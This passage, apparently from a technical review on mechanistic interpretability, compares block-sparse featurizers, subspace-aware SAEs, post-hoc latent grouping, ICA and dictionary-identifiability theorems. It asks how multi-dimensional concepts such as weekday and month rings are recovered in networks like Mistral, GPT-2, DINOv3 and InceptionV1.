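Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too slow in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. All three sum $z_gD_g$ over the active blocks and train to minimize reconstruction error.

| Featurizer | How it computes the coordinates | Which blocks stay on | Extra rule in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A learned encoder | The $k$ longest | Limits the overall size of each block's directions |
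| Grassmannian | The block's own directions, times one learned scale | The $k$ longest | Keeps the directions in a block perpendicular and of unit length |
| Group Lasso | A learned encoder | Those above a learned threshold | Adds a penalty on the sum of block lengths |

The Group Lasso version also shortens every block that it doesn't set to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the coordinates $(1.2, 1.6)$, of length 2, become $(0.9, 1.2)$, of length 1.5, while any block of length 0.5 or less becomes zero. The direction within a shortened block stays the same, but its length shrinks, much as activations do in an L1 SAE.

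None of the three uses a ReLU, which would make the coordinates non-negative and restrict each block to a wedge of its subspace. An ordinary SAE has this restriction, so it needs at least three atoms to reach every point of a plane, while a block whose coordinates can be negative needs only two directions.

The Grassmannian version is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. Specifying three perpendicular unit vectors in a 768-dimensional space takes 2,298 free numbers, but specifying the subspace they span takes only 2,295. The other three are the angles of rotation within the subspace, which the objective does not determine.

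To test recovery, Fel and colleagues planted 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Together the shapes need about 237 dimensions, so their subspaces must overlap. Each input was the sum of four features, without noise. For each feature, they found the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's true contribution that block alone reconstructed.

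The three featurizers scored an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 from fitting the true subspaces directly. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The SAE could use only as many atoms per feature as the feature has dimensions, so its score measures how compactly it represents a feature. An SAE that tiles a feature with many atoms scores badly even if those atoms together reconstruct the shape well. The score doesn't depend on the axes inside a block, so even a perfect score would give no evidence about them.

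In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test with a Grassmannian model and got a mean of only 0.77. Fel and colleagues reported each model at its best setting from a sweep, which may explain part of the gap. The rest seems to come from features that the model split across blocks, and a later subsection returns to those.

### How many dimensions a concept uses

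In a real network the true features are unknown, and reconstruction alone can't determine the block size because it improves whenever blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues therefore compared models by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total covers which blocks are on, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

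Grouping directions into blocks greatly reduces the bits needed to identify which ones are active. With 8,192 blocks of three directions and 16 blocks active, naming the active blocks takes 164 bits. An ordinary SAE with the same total of 24,576 directions and 48 active latents needs 497 bits to name the active latents.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 models on the last layer of DINOv3, an image model. They fixed reconstruction accuracy at 80% of the variance because DINOv3's classification and segmentation scores hardly dropped at that level. For the Grassmannian featurizer, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best size fell as the dictionary grew. For the vanilla featurizer, the best size was between one and three, so at some settings an ordinary SAE with signed latents did as well as any block. Because the minima are shallow, Fel and colleagues trust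 the general direction of the effect more than any exact block size.

In the comparison with SAEs, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed along each curve while $b$ grows, so naming the active blocks takes the same number of bits for every $b$, and larger blocks only add directions. The gain over $b=1$ therefore comes from a smaller leftover error, not from needing fewer bits to name what is active, as in the example above.

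Fel and colleagues estimate concept size from the stable rank of each block's code, which is the ratio of its total variation to the variation along its strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even in blocks with 16 dimensions, and they conclude that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

This number depends heavily on the measure. The effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight, was about 60% to 66% of the available dimensions in the vanilla and Grassmannian models at $b=16$, or roughly ten. The stable rank can be well below the number of dimensions a block uses. For example, the curve-orientation block in InceptionV1 has 89% of its variance in three planes, so it clearly uses six dimensions. If the variance in each plane is evenly divided, its stable rank would be only 2.3 to 3.4, depending on whether one applies the formula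 to the covariance or to the codes. A safer reading is that two to four directions dominate a typical block. A block with 16 dimensions could also hold several small concepts, and neither measure would detect this.

Some blocks track one physical quantity. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and found one block whose length varied with the amount of light on the object and another whose length varied with the amount of shadow. Both blocks responded to all twelve objects.

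### The subspace-aware SAE

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, suits language poorly, since its structure may be hierarchical or spread over time. But Dalili and Mahdavi applied it to language models with SASA, which selects the groups with the largest norms, much as the vanilla featurizer does. Its Mistral 7B version has 4,096 groups of eight directions, with ten groups active per token.

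They add a penalty on the rank of each group. If $E_k$ is the encoder of group $k$ and $D_k$ its decoder, the product $W_k=D_kE_k$ maps an activation to the group's contribution. The penalty is

$$\lambda_{\dim}\sum_k\lVert D_kE_k\rVert_* ,$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ adds up the singular values, the factors by which the map stretches its inputs along perpendicular directions. This pushes unneeded singular values towards zero, so a wide group can shrink to fit a small feature. The penalty depends only on the product $W_k$, so it leaves the rotation inside the group open as well.

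Their guarantee covers one feature at a time. Suppose the feature is uniformly distributed over a sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of dimension $d\ge2$, each group has at least $d$ directions, only one group may be active, and $\lambda_{\dim}$ lies between 0 and $t^2/d$. Then, at every global minimum of the objective, almost every input is assigned to the same group, and that group's map spans exactly the feature's subspace. The map is unique, apart from which group carries it.

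For a ring of radius 1 with $\lambda_{\dim}=0.1$, one group gives a lower total loss than two. A single group scales the whole ring by 0.9, for a total loss of 0.190. If two groups each cover the half of the ring nearest their own axis, each still needs both directions of the plane, and the lowest total loss is 0.333. For seven equally spaced weekdays, the loss is also 0.190 with one group, compared with 0.578 with seven groups of one direction each. This is the reverse of the L1 result, where one atom per day was best.

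The rank penalty does all of this work. With $\lambda_{\dim}=0$, one group and two groups both reconstruct the ring perfectly, so they tie.

The limit of one active group also matters. If two groups may be active, each can take one axis of the plane, and both can be active on every input. The singular values then have the same sum as in a single group, so the two solutions tie again. The rank penalty therefore discourages two groups from each covering the whole plane, but not from splitting it.

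In practice, the penalty also shrinks groups only part of the way to the dimension of the features they represent. In a synthetic test with groups of ten directions, it cut the average rank of groups representing one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while groups for eight-dimensional features stayed at about 8.

During training, Dalili and Mahdavi rescale every decoder direction to unit length, which affects the axes but isn't part of their theory. If the directions in a group aren't perpendicular, most rotations would break this unit-length rule, so it can remove up to five of the 15 free angles in a group of six. Nothing in the data favours the remaining choices, so the rule is a convention.

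### Months in Mistral and the cost in reconstruction

SASA represented month names in Mistral 7B far more compactly than an ordinary SAE, with eight groups instead of 77 latents, but it still didn't put the months in one group. Two of the eight groups supplied 67% of the total length over month names. Inside the dominant group, the average codes of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

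Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether Mistral uses the group. They gave it sentences such as "The class meets on Monday", followed by a repetition that stopped just before the name. For month sentences, the model put 86.1% of its next-word probability on month names. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered this to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing, and removing the weekday group's subspace left 84.7%. The model therefore uses the month subspace, but the month is also represented elsewhere.

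The coordinates within a group also distinguish the members of a family. Across ten families, a linear classifier identified the correct member, such as the right weekday, colour or country, 86.2% of the time from the six coordinates of one SASA group, compared with 68.9% from up to six latents of the best ordinary SAE. The classifier would do equally well after any rotation of the six coordinates, because it uses all of them.

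Block sparsity makes reconstruction worse, and wider groups make it worse still. With 12,288 directions and 60 active coordinates, TopK kept 99.2% of GPT-2's predictive ability, groups of two directions kept 98.2%, and groups of six kept 97.3%. A group of six uses six coordinates even for a one-dimensional feature, so 60 active coordinates can represent only ten features at a time instead of up to 60.

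In Mistral the result was reversed. SASA kept 95.1% with 80 active coordinates, while a published L1 SAE with twice as many directions kept 94.1% with 285. But SASA and the SAE differed in training data and sparsity rule, so the GPT-2 comparison is more reliable.

### Grouping ordinary latents after training

Another method trains an ordinary SAE and then groups its latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the angles between their atoms, and so found circular representations of weekdays, months and years in GPT-2.

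Clustering atoms by direction works on a fine tiling. For Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi linked every two atoms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and took each connected chain as a group. This rule connects all the atoms in any ring of six or more evenly spaced atoms. Four atoms at right angles have cosines of 0 and −1, so the method finds no group and misses the compact basis that one would most like an SAE to learn. It also produces false groups, since atoms that share a parent direction are similar even if they form a hierarchy.

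Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire. They record only whether each latent is on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for interacting magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The fields $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how latents $i$ and $j$ affect each other after accounting for all the others. If two latents fire together only because both depend on a third, their coupling can be close to zero.

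The sign of the coupling shows how the SAE represents the manifold. Couplings are positive between latents that span the manifold together, since these fire together, and negative between latents that tile it, since these cover different parts and exclude each other. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Grouping latents by strong couplings of either sign therefore lets the method find both a basis and a tiling.

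In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the manifolds for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-firing, the chance that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three manifolds most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation sizes did not separate them clearly. However, the test was small, with three latents per manifold and so only nine pairs from the same manifold, and clustering by direction had worked on the GPT-2 weekdays.

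They then applied the method to a whole SAE without using labels. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. With 32,768 latents, there are about 537 million couplings to estimate, and many latents respond to several things at once, which makes the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround whose quality is limited by the underlying tiling.

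Concepts that tend to appear together cause a further problem because their latents also fire together. Jerpelea and Ananthram measured this by making some of their planted features co-occur. The table gives the average share of a feature's contribution that one group recovered. Both grouping methods use firing statistics. The SAE had as many parameters as the block model.

| Method | Features independent | Features correlated |
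|---|---|---|
| SAE, no grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation, like the Ising model, discounts indirect links, and it degraded less than ValuePCA. The block model did not degrade, perhaps because it learns its groups from reconstruction and doesn't need the latents' firing statistics.

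### One concept in two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block models on the same data with different seeds. In each run, a feature needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, but some, such as circles and Swiss rolls, needed several blocks in other runs.

When two blocks shared a feature, they usually held nearly perpendicular parts of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the same feature around the third pass through the data, their subspaces became more alike for a while, and then they moved apart until each covered what the other missed. At that point, small training steps no longer tend to remove either block.

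The splits persisted with 128, 256 and 512 blocks for 128 features, so a shortage of blocks didn't cause them. The number of active blocks mattered more. With four active blocks for four active features, a split feature takes up a block that another feature needs, so most of these splits are probably poor minima rather than ties with the unsplit solution. With eight active blocks, every feature split. This rule doesn't penalize using a spare block, so splitting a feature across two blocks should do at least as well as using one. It may even do better, because the encoder also picks up interference from other features and a second block could help correct it. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't report the losses that would distinguish these possibilities.

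Their remedy is a new selection rule, in which the model goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any whose subspace overlaps noticeably with one it has already accepted. Two blocks that share a feature therefore cannot be selected together, which pushes each of them to learn the whole feature. Once their overlap becomes large, the block that has been selected over the other more often keeps the feature permanently. The remedy raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data.

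Fixed block sizes also force splits when a feature has more dimensions than a block. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test, 12-dimensional features needed an average of 2.0 groups of eight directions, as expected. The objective largely does not determine how such a feature is divided between its two groups.

### Several concepts in one block

Minimizing the number of active blocks favors the opposite error, which is merging unrelated features into one block. Suppose two unrelated one-dimensional features each appear in 10% of inputs. In separate blocks, they need an average of 0.20 active blocks per input. In one shared block, they need 0.19, because both features can use it at once, and the reconstruction is just as good. The rank penalty in SASA doesn't prevent this. If the two directions are perpendicular, their singular values have the same sum whether or not they share a block. Merging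 reduces the count most for concepts that often appear together.

Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three line-segment features in a single three-dimensional block. In SASA for GPT-2, one group of six directions responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons. These may be parts of one broad concept of time, or several concepts that happened to fit in one group.

Merging also discards information present in the data. Three one-dimensional features that seldom occur together lie along three distinct lines, which an ordinary SAE would find. Once they share a block, the objective has the same value for every rotation of the three axes. A second step could search each block for such lines, or apply Engels and colleagues' test for whether a feature splits into independent parts or a mixture.

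Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to solve this with small blocks for directions and larger ones for manifolds, using 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three. The larger blocks were selected too often, partly because a larger subspace picks up more of everything else in the activation, and the line segments ended up in them. Dividing each length by the square root of the block size caused the smallest blocks to be selected too often instead, and two other rules also failed. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a model with the right assignment would have a lower loss than the one with equal-sized blocks, but training never reached it. Once a feature had settled in a block, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

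So the researcher still has to choose the block size. Description length, a rank penalty and reconstruction each favour a different size, and a two-dimensional concept can be recovered as half a block, one block or two blocks.

### Where the curve lies inside its block

Finding the right subspace does not determine the shape of the data inside it. A block that spans the weekday plane can reconstruct every point in the plane equally sparsely, including the centre of the ring, where no weekday lies. The ring appears only in the coordinates of actual inputs, and Monday may be at 10 degrees in one run and 200 degrees in another. Rotating or reflecting the axes aligns the two rings, as in the earlier comparisons of month rings, but the starting point and direction around the ring are still conventions.

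To read a block, Fel and colleagues replace its learned axes with the principal components of its contributions, though principal components don't determine the axes when the contributions form an even ring. To move along a concept in the image generator SDXL, they fitted a grid of points to the block's activations and set the block to one grid point at a time. They needed the grid because the activations lie on a curved surface inside the block, so a straight line between two of them can pass through points that no real input produces.

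Fitting a shape afterwards can also add structure that the block doesn't have. For SASA's GPT-2 group, Dalili and Mahdavi show the months as a circle after fitting a linear map from the six coordinates to twelve evenly spaced targets in calendar order. Even if the months' average codes were random, such a map would explain about 55% of the targets' variance, because it fits only twelve points with six coordinates. The ring in Mistral is better evidence, since they found it with principal components, without using the calendar order.

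## When the data or the network fix the axes

A block model can recover the weekday plane, but it doesn't determine how the axes are rotated within the plane. Determining that requires further information about the activations or the network. The coordinates might be statistically independent along only one set of axes, some inputs might activate one axis without the other, the points might form clusters or corners, or later layers might read the plane along particular directions.

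### Independent coordinates

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the coordinates are independent, so that knowing one coordinate gives no information about the others. Suppose a vector $x$ of independent sources passes through an unknown invertible matrix $M$, and a researcher observes only $y = Mx$. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the data determine the sources if at most one of them follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. In the form that Nelson and colleagues quote in their paper on statistical and structural identifiability, any other matrix $F$ that writes $y$ as a mixture of independent sources satisfies

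$$F = M\Lambda P,$$

where $\Lambda$ rescales the sources or flips their signs and $P$ reorders them. The axes are therefore fixed up to order and scale.

This result fails for Gaussian sources when there are two or more of them. *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging* (2021) proves that an arbitrary orthogonal matrix can mix the Gaussian sources with one another, while the non-Gaussian sources stay fixed up to order and sign.

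Excess kurtosis helps to explain why Gaussian sources are special. It is a variable's fourth moment divided by its squared variance, minus 3, which makes it zero for a bell curve. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, centred on zero and of equal variance, then a coordinate at angle $\varphi$ between them has an excess kurtosis of

$$\cos^4\!\varphi\;\kappa(x_1)+\sin^4\!\varphi\;\kappa(x_2).$$

Mixing moves the excess kurtosis towards zero, because $\cos^4\varphi+\sin^4\varphi$ is below 1 everywhere between the axes. A simple form of ICA rotates the axes until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. For two Gaussian sources, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle, so this method cannot identify the axes.

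The table applies this rule to some of the planar examples from earlier sections.

| Points in the plane | Excess kurtosis along the original axes | Along the diagonals | Axes that ICA selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0 | None |
| Evenly filled square | −1.2 | −0.6 | Original |
| The same square, feature absent from 90% of tokens | 15 | 21 | Diagonals |
| Four points on the axes | −1 | −2 | Diagonals |
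| Uniform ring | −1.5 | −1.5 | None |
| Seven equally spaced weekdays | −1.5 | −1.5 | None |

In the toy model with the evenly filled square, an L1 penalty led to the diagonals instead of the planted axes, but ICA recovers the planted axes.

The third row shows that the rule above fails when the feature is often absent. Both coordinates are zero on the tokens where it is absent, so they are no longer independent over the whole dataset. If the feature is missing from more than 30% of tokens, the rule selects the diagonals instead. Concepts are missing from nearly all tokens, so one would have to run ICA only on the tokens where the block is active.

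With four points on the axes, ICA and the L1 penalty again select different bases, and both choices are valid. The L1 penalty selects the axes through the points, which suits two signed features that never occur together. ICA selects the diagonals, along which the same points are the four outcomes of two independent coin flips. This suits two features that are always present. Both descriptions generate exactly the same data, so choosing between them requires assuming beforehand either that features are sparse or that they are independent.

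The ring and the weekdays have no independent coordinates at any angle. Nelson and colleagues warn about this case, since the theorem guarantees that a decomposition into independent sources is unique if one exists, but not that one exists. ICA software will still return two axes for the weekdays, but noise or small irregularities will determine them.

### Independent subspaces

Independent subspace analysis extends the idea to sources that are vectors, such as a point in the weekday plane. The vectors must be independent of one another, but the coordinates within each may depend on each other. According to *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, the data then determine the sources up to their order and an invertible linear map inside each subspace. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, reduces this map to a rotation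 or reflection. So independence leaves the same freedom inside a subspace as block sparsity does.

Independent subspace analysis can find subspaces that sparsity misses. If every text that mentions a weekday also mentions a clock time, counting active blocks cannot separate the weekday plane from the clock-time plane, but subspace analysis can if the two values vary independently. The method requires sources that don't split into smaller independent parts. Four independent one-dimensional sources, for example, can be grouped into two pairs in three ways, and the pairs are equally independent in all three.

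*Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves that, under a condition on the sources' entropies, one can run ordinary ICA and then sort its axes into groups. Evenly filled rings meet the condition. For two independent rings, ICA would return four axes, two in each plane, but a researcher who looked at them one by one could easily miss that the angle of each pair within its plane is arbitrary.

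### Independence in trained networks

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the representations of trained networks, where the ambiguity is a rotation of the whole space. They prove that if the representations from two training runs match up to a linear map with error $\epsilon$, then whitening and ICA make them match up to order and sign, with an error of $K\epsilon+K'\epsilon^2$ for constants $K$ and $K'$.

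ICA resolved some of the rotation between separately trained networks, but left most of it in the language model tested. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, the mismatch, measured as a share of the representation's diameter, was 0.219 after the best reordering and 0.150 after the best rotation, which was fitted using both networks' activations on the same inputs. ICA, run on each network separately, reduced the mismatch to 0.202, or 25% of the possible improvement. For one pair of masked autoencoders, image models that learn by filling in hidden patches, ICA achieved 59%.

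Their clearest evidence that the axes matter comes from a model of microscope images. They trained decision trees, which read one coordinate at a time, to tell treated cells from untreated ones, using either ICA axes or a random rotation of the same whitened data. ICA did better for all six genes. For MTOR, it scored 0.705 against 0.679, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both versions contain the same information, so the gain must come from ICA axes lining up better with a biological variable than random ones do, though the network itself may not use the ICA axes.

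ICA also returns at most as many axes as the space has dimensions. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions but probably contain far more features, so ICA cannot replace an SAE there. It is better suited to a small block that an SAE or block model has already isolated.

### Inputs that leave some coordinates at zero

Sparsity can identify axes if some inputs use one axis without the others. Peng and colleagues prove a strong version of this. They assume that every activation is a non-negative combination of at most $K$ out of $M$ atoms, that no $2K$ atoms are close to linearly dependent, and that the codes are $K$-rich. $K$-richness means that, for every group $S$ of $K$ atoms, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the codes that use only atoms in $S$.

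Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must be the same one in a different order, unless it is less economical. It cannot use fewer active atoms per input, and if it has fewer than $M$ atoms, some inputs must need at least $2K$ of them. When the rival dictionary $B$ has the same $M$ and $K$, the proof takes three steps:

1. Each activation built from the atoms in $S$ lies in the span of some $K$ atoms of $B$. There are finitely many such spans, and by richness they cannot share the activations out between them, so one of them contains the whole span of $S$.
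2. Both spans have $K$ dimensions, so they are equal.
3. Two groups that share only atom $i$ have spans that meet in the line along that atom. The matching spans in $B$ meet in the same line, so $B$ contains the same atom.

Suppose that atoms 1 and 2 represent a two-dimensional feature and are always active together. If a group $S$ contains atom 1 but not atom 2, every code that uses only atoms in $S$ has a zero for atom 1, since atom 1 is never active without atom 2. These codes all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, which violates richness.

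The dictionary is then no longer unique. If the two atoms are perpendicular and their activations fill the square between 0 and 1, tilting each atom outwards by 10 degrees gives a pair 110 degrees apart that still reproduces every point with two non-negative activations. Many other angles also work.

The theorem also does not cover a ring around the origin, for a different reason. A non-negative code for the ring needs at least three atoms in its plane, and these are linearly dependent, so more data would not make the theorem apply.

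Hierarchies also violate richness, because "poodle" never appears without "dog", but they leave less ambiguity. Peng and colleagues note that one can subtract any positive amount of the parent's direction from the child's atom and compensate by increasing the parent's activation. This changes the child's atom, but both atoms still fire on the same inputs. Rotating the axes of a plane, by contrast, usually also changes which inputs each axis fires on.

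### How many points fix a basis

*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2019) studies when a finite set of points determines a dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions, $r$, if each point uses at most $k<r$ atoms. This matches the search for axes inside a block. In three dimensions with $k=2$, every point lies on one of three planes through the origin, and each atom lies along the line where two of these planes meet. If no point has a zero coordinate, none of the points lie on these planes, so the planes can't be used to find the atoms.

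Their condition requires on the order of $r^3/(r-k)^2$ points, spread well among the subspaces that contain all atoms but one. For a block of six dimensions and $k=3$ this is 24, up to a constant factor, whereas two earlier conditions they review require 80 and 1,200. For a block of this size, those earlier conditions apply only up to $k=3$, while theirs applies up to $k=5$, where only one coordinate has to be zero. A block that fires on thousands of tokens has enough points under any of these conditions, so the limiting requirement is that coordinates be zero.

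The points also have to be spread out, as Cohen and Gillis show with nine points in three dimensions. Two different sets of three atoms define three planes each, and each plane of one set crosses each plane of the other in a line, giving nine lines. If one point is placed on each line, every point uses at most two atoms from either set, so both bases fit perfectly, even though every plane contains three points. Random points would almost never fall this way, but an earlier published theorem did not account for the case.

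These results apply to blocks that have merged several single-direction features, since most points in such a block have some zero coordinates. They don't apply to the weekday plane, where $r=2$ and $k=1$, because they would require all the points to lie on two lines, and the seven days lie around a circle.

*On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a much stricter sparsity requirement. It proves that an SAE with a sparse activation function and enough latents recovers the true features when sparsity is extreme, meaning that an input with any active feature almost always has exactly one. Real activations are far from this limit. If there were many independent features, with 20 active on average, only about 4 inputs in 100 million would contain exactly one.

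Cui and colleagues also argue that extreme sparsity is necessary, but their argument is weak. Their counterexample has two features that point in opposite directions and a third perpendicular to both, and they say the SAE fails when the third is active with one of the opposite pair. By their own formula, the SAE recovers that input correctly. It does fail when the two opposite features are active together, since they cancel out, but this only shows that opposite features must not occur together. Peng and colleagues prove uniqueness with $K$ features active at once. This result conflicts less with the claim that extreme sparsity is necessary than it seems to, because Cui and colleagues study a single-layer encoder whose weights are tied to its decoder, whereas Peng and colleagues allow any method of finding the code.

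### Clusters and corners

Separate clusters or sharp corners give a shape distinctive points that a smooth ring lacks. If the weekdays are seven discrete states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, the data define seven directions in the plane. But a plane needs only two axes, and nothing about the seven directions singles out two of them.

A symmetry argument makes this precise. Rotating seven equally spaced points by 51.4 degrees leaves the set of points unchanged, so a rule that depends only on the points must return a set of axes that is also unchanged. But a single pair of perpendicular axes is unchanged only when the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees. Such a rule therefore can't pick one pair for the weekdays and must return either seven pairs or none. For the months, it must return at least three. With four equally spaced points, symmetry allows the pair of axes through the points, but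 it also allows the pair halfway between them, which is why ICA and the L1 penalty could disagree.

In a trained network the spacing is never exactly equal, so the irregularities will single out one set of axes. One would want to see the same axes in other models or datasets before giving them a meaning.

Corners can also suggest more than one set of axes. The corners of a square lie along its diagonals, while its edges run parallel to a different pair of axes. A triangle has three corners in two dimensions, and a point inside it is naturally described by three weights that add up to 1, one for each corner. These weights are unique, but the three corners do not form a basis for the plane. This description works well for concepts with a few typical cases and mixtures between them.

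Some curved shapes may arise from discrete features, like the manifold of dates that Peng and colleagues studied. They embedded the names of all 366 days of the year with Gemini Embedding 2 and kept only the activations of twelve month-related latents, picked by inspection, from their largest SAE. The principal components of these activations reproduced the manifold. Since they ignored the latents' directions, the shape came entirely from how the activations overlap.

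This doesn't show that the network stores dates as separate single-direction features, because twelve tiles spaced around a ring would also overlap with their neighbours and produce a ring. Counting the dimensions that the twelve atoms span would help distinguish the two cases.

### How the network reads a ring

Even if the data do not determine the axes, later layers might respond differently to different directions in a subspace. The interventions described in the opening section, in which Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's place on the ring, cannot settle this, because moving an activation from Monday's place to Friday's changes it by the same vector whichever axes describe the move. The result is evidence about the plane but not about axes inside it.

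A suitable experiment would move the activation a small distance in many directions and measure how much the output changes. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change as the activation moves within the plane. A small step $u$ then changes the output by a vector of squared length about $u^\top J^\top J\,u$, and the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ are the directions of greatest and least effect. If these directions were the same at every point on the ring, they would be axes fixed by the network. For instance, the output of a network that mainly separated weekends from working days would change most for steps along one line through the ring.

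If a network treats the seven days alike, however, the average of $J^\top J$ around the ring must stay the same when the plane is rotated by 51.4 degrees. A symmetric two-by-two matrix with this property is a multiple of the identity, so on average a step has the same effect in every direction. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days, which suggests that the plane is divided into seven regions, one for each day.

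### Curve detectors

Neurons seem a better source of axes than SAE latents because they are part of the network. Each neuron applies a non-linear function to one weighted sum of its inputs. A rotation would mix those sums, so the network itself determines the direction of each neuron's input weights.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 each respond to a narrow range of orientations. Together they cover most of the full 360 degrees, but leave gaps. SAE latents trained on the same layer fill most of these gaps, but each latent also responds to only a narrow range. Since one block holds the whole curve manifold, Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and the SAE latents are both fractured views of one continuous object.

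This supports the block as the better description of what the layer represents, but the neurons still form a tiling. Fel and colleagues attribute the large number of SAE latents to the SAE, not the network. This seems right for the latents, since a larger dictionary would divide the orientations more finely, but the number of curve neurons doesn't depend on any dictionary. The network therefore singles out particular directions in the curve subspace, but there are more of them than the ring needs, and they are spread around it. Four neurons at right angles would have defined axes, but these neurons cover many orientations and so define another tiling, though every researcher who studies this network will find the same one.

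Fel and colleagues use the block to explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. They propose that these neurons read the plane in which the block's contribution circles twice for each full turn of the curve, so a half turn brings it back to the same point. If so, these neurons single out one plane of the block but don't fix the axes inside it.

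### Positions along a curve

For a ring, it may be better to drop the axes and describe each point by its position along the curve, which depends only on a conventional starting point and direction. A scale with two ends, such as temperature, has a natural starting point at each end, so the only choice is which end to start from.

Distance along the curve also represents the separation between distant values better than straight-line distance does. On a ring of radius one, neighbouring weekdays are 0.87 apart in a straight line and 0.90 apart along the ring. Days three steps apart are 1.95 and 2.69 apart. Three steps are therefore about 2.2 times as long as one step in a straight line, but exactly three times as long along the ring.

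Equal distances along the curve don't always correspond to equal differences in the concept. They do in an example from Nelson and colleagues, in which a white square slides across a black image. Wherever the square is, a small shift turns the same number of pixels white on one side and black on the other, so equal shifts produce equal changes in the image. The square's edges have to be blurred slightly for the path length to be finite. If the square can also grow, equal shifts no longer always produce equal changes, because shifting a large square changes more pixels than shifting a small one. For weekdays, the gaps around the ring are uneven although the calendar spaces the days equally.

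The curve block in InceptionV1 shows how far a natural coordinate can fix the axes. Its three main planes span a six-dimensional subspace, whose axes have 15 free angles. Suppose the planes are perpendicular and the contribution moves round an exact circle in each. Its speed is then constant, so distance along its path is proportional to the orientation of the curve in the image, and the number of turns in each plane (one, two or three) distinguishes the planes. The axes of all three planes can be aligned with a common starting orientation. Moving that starting point by an angle $\theta_0$ turns the axes by $\theta_0$, $2\theta_0$ and $3\theta_0$ in the three planes, so only one free angle remains, plus the direction of travel.

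Under the same assumptions, the smaller circles help separate nearby orientations more than their variance suggests. The first plane holds 59% of the block's variance and the third only 12%, but the contribution moves around its circle three times as fast in the third plane as in the first. Together, the three planes separate nearby orientations about twice as far as the first plane alone would.

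This solution works only for curves. On a flat two-dimensional sheet, distances along the surface determine each point's coordinates only up to a shift, a rotation and a reflection, so the axes are again undetermined. On a sphere, three angles remain free, two for the position of the poles and one for the prime meridian. This is why Nelson and colleagues also need ICA. In their theory, preserving distances leaves a rotation undetermined, and ICA resolves it using the independence of the underlying factors.

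### Rotations between networks

The whole activation spaces of two networks trained from different seeds may differ by a rotation. Suppose later layers read an activation $h$ through a matrix $W$. For any orthogonal $Q$, a network with activation $Qh$ and reading matrix $WQ^\top$ computes the same result, because $WQ^\top Qh = Wh$. Peng and colleagues make the same point about their atoms, whose directions need not agree between models even if the features do.

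This rotation is harmless within a single network because it moves the activations, the subspaces and any canonical axes together. It matters when someone compares dictionaries from two different networks by the angles between their atoms, a method that can be used for two SAEs trained on the same network.

The most direct test is an informal LessWrong post by an independent researcher, titled *Features of SAEs are universal*. The researcher took nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds and applied an SAE trained on one copy to the activations of the others. Reconstruction was mostly worse than predicting the average activation, and variance explained ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer. After the researcher fitted one rotation for each pair of networks at each layer, variance explained rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations looked like random draws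 from all possible rotations. The researcher has not tested models larger than 71 million parameters.

Two other results in *Features of SAEs are universal* make this hard to interpret. First, the atoms of SAEs from different seeds already matched without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the spaces differed by a random rotation, an atom's best match among 16,000 others in 512 dimensions would typically be about 0.2, so the spaces cannot differ in this way unless something else, such as a shared initialisation of the SAEs, made the atoms similar. Second, random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the means and covariances, not that the networks share features.

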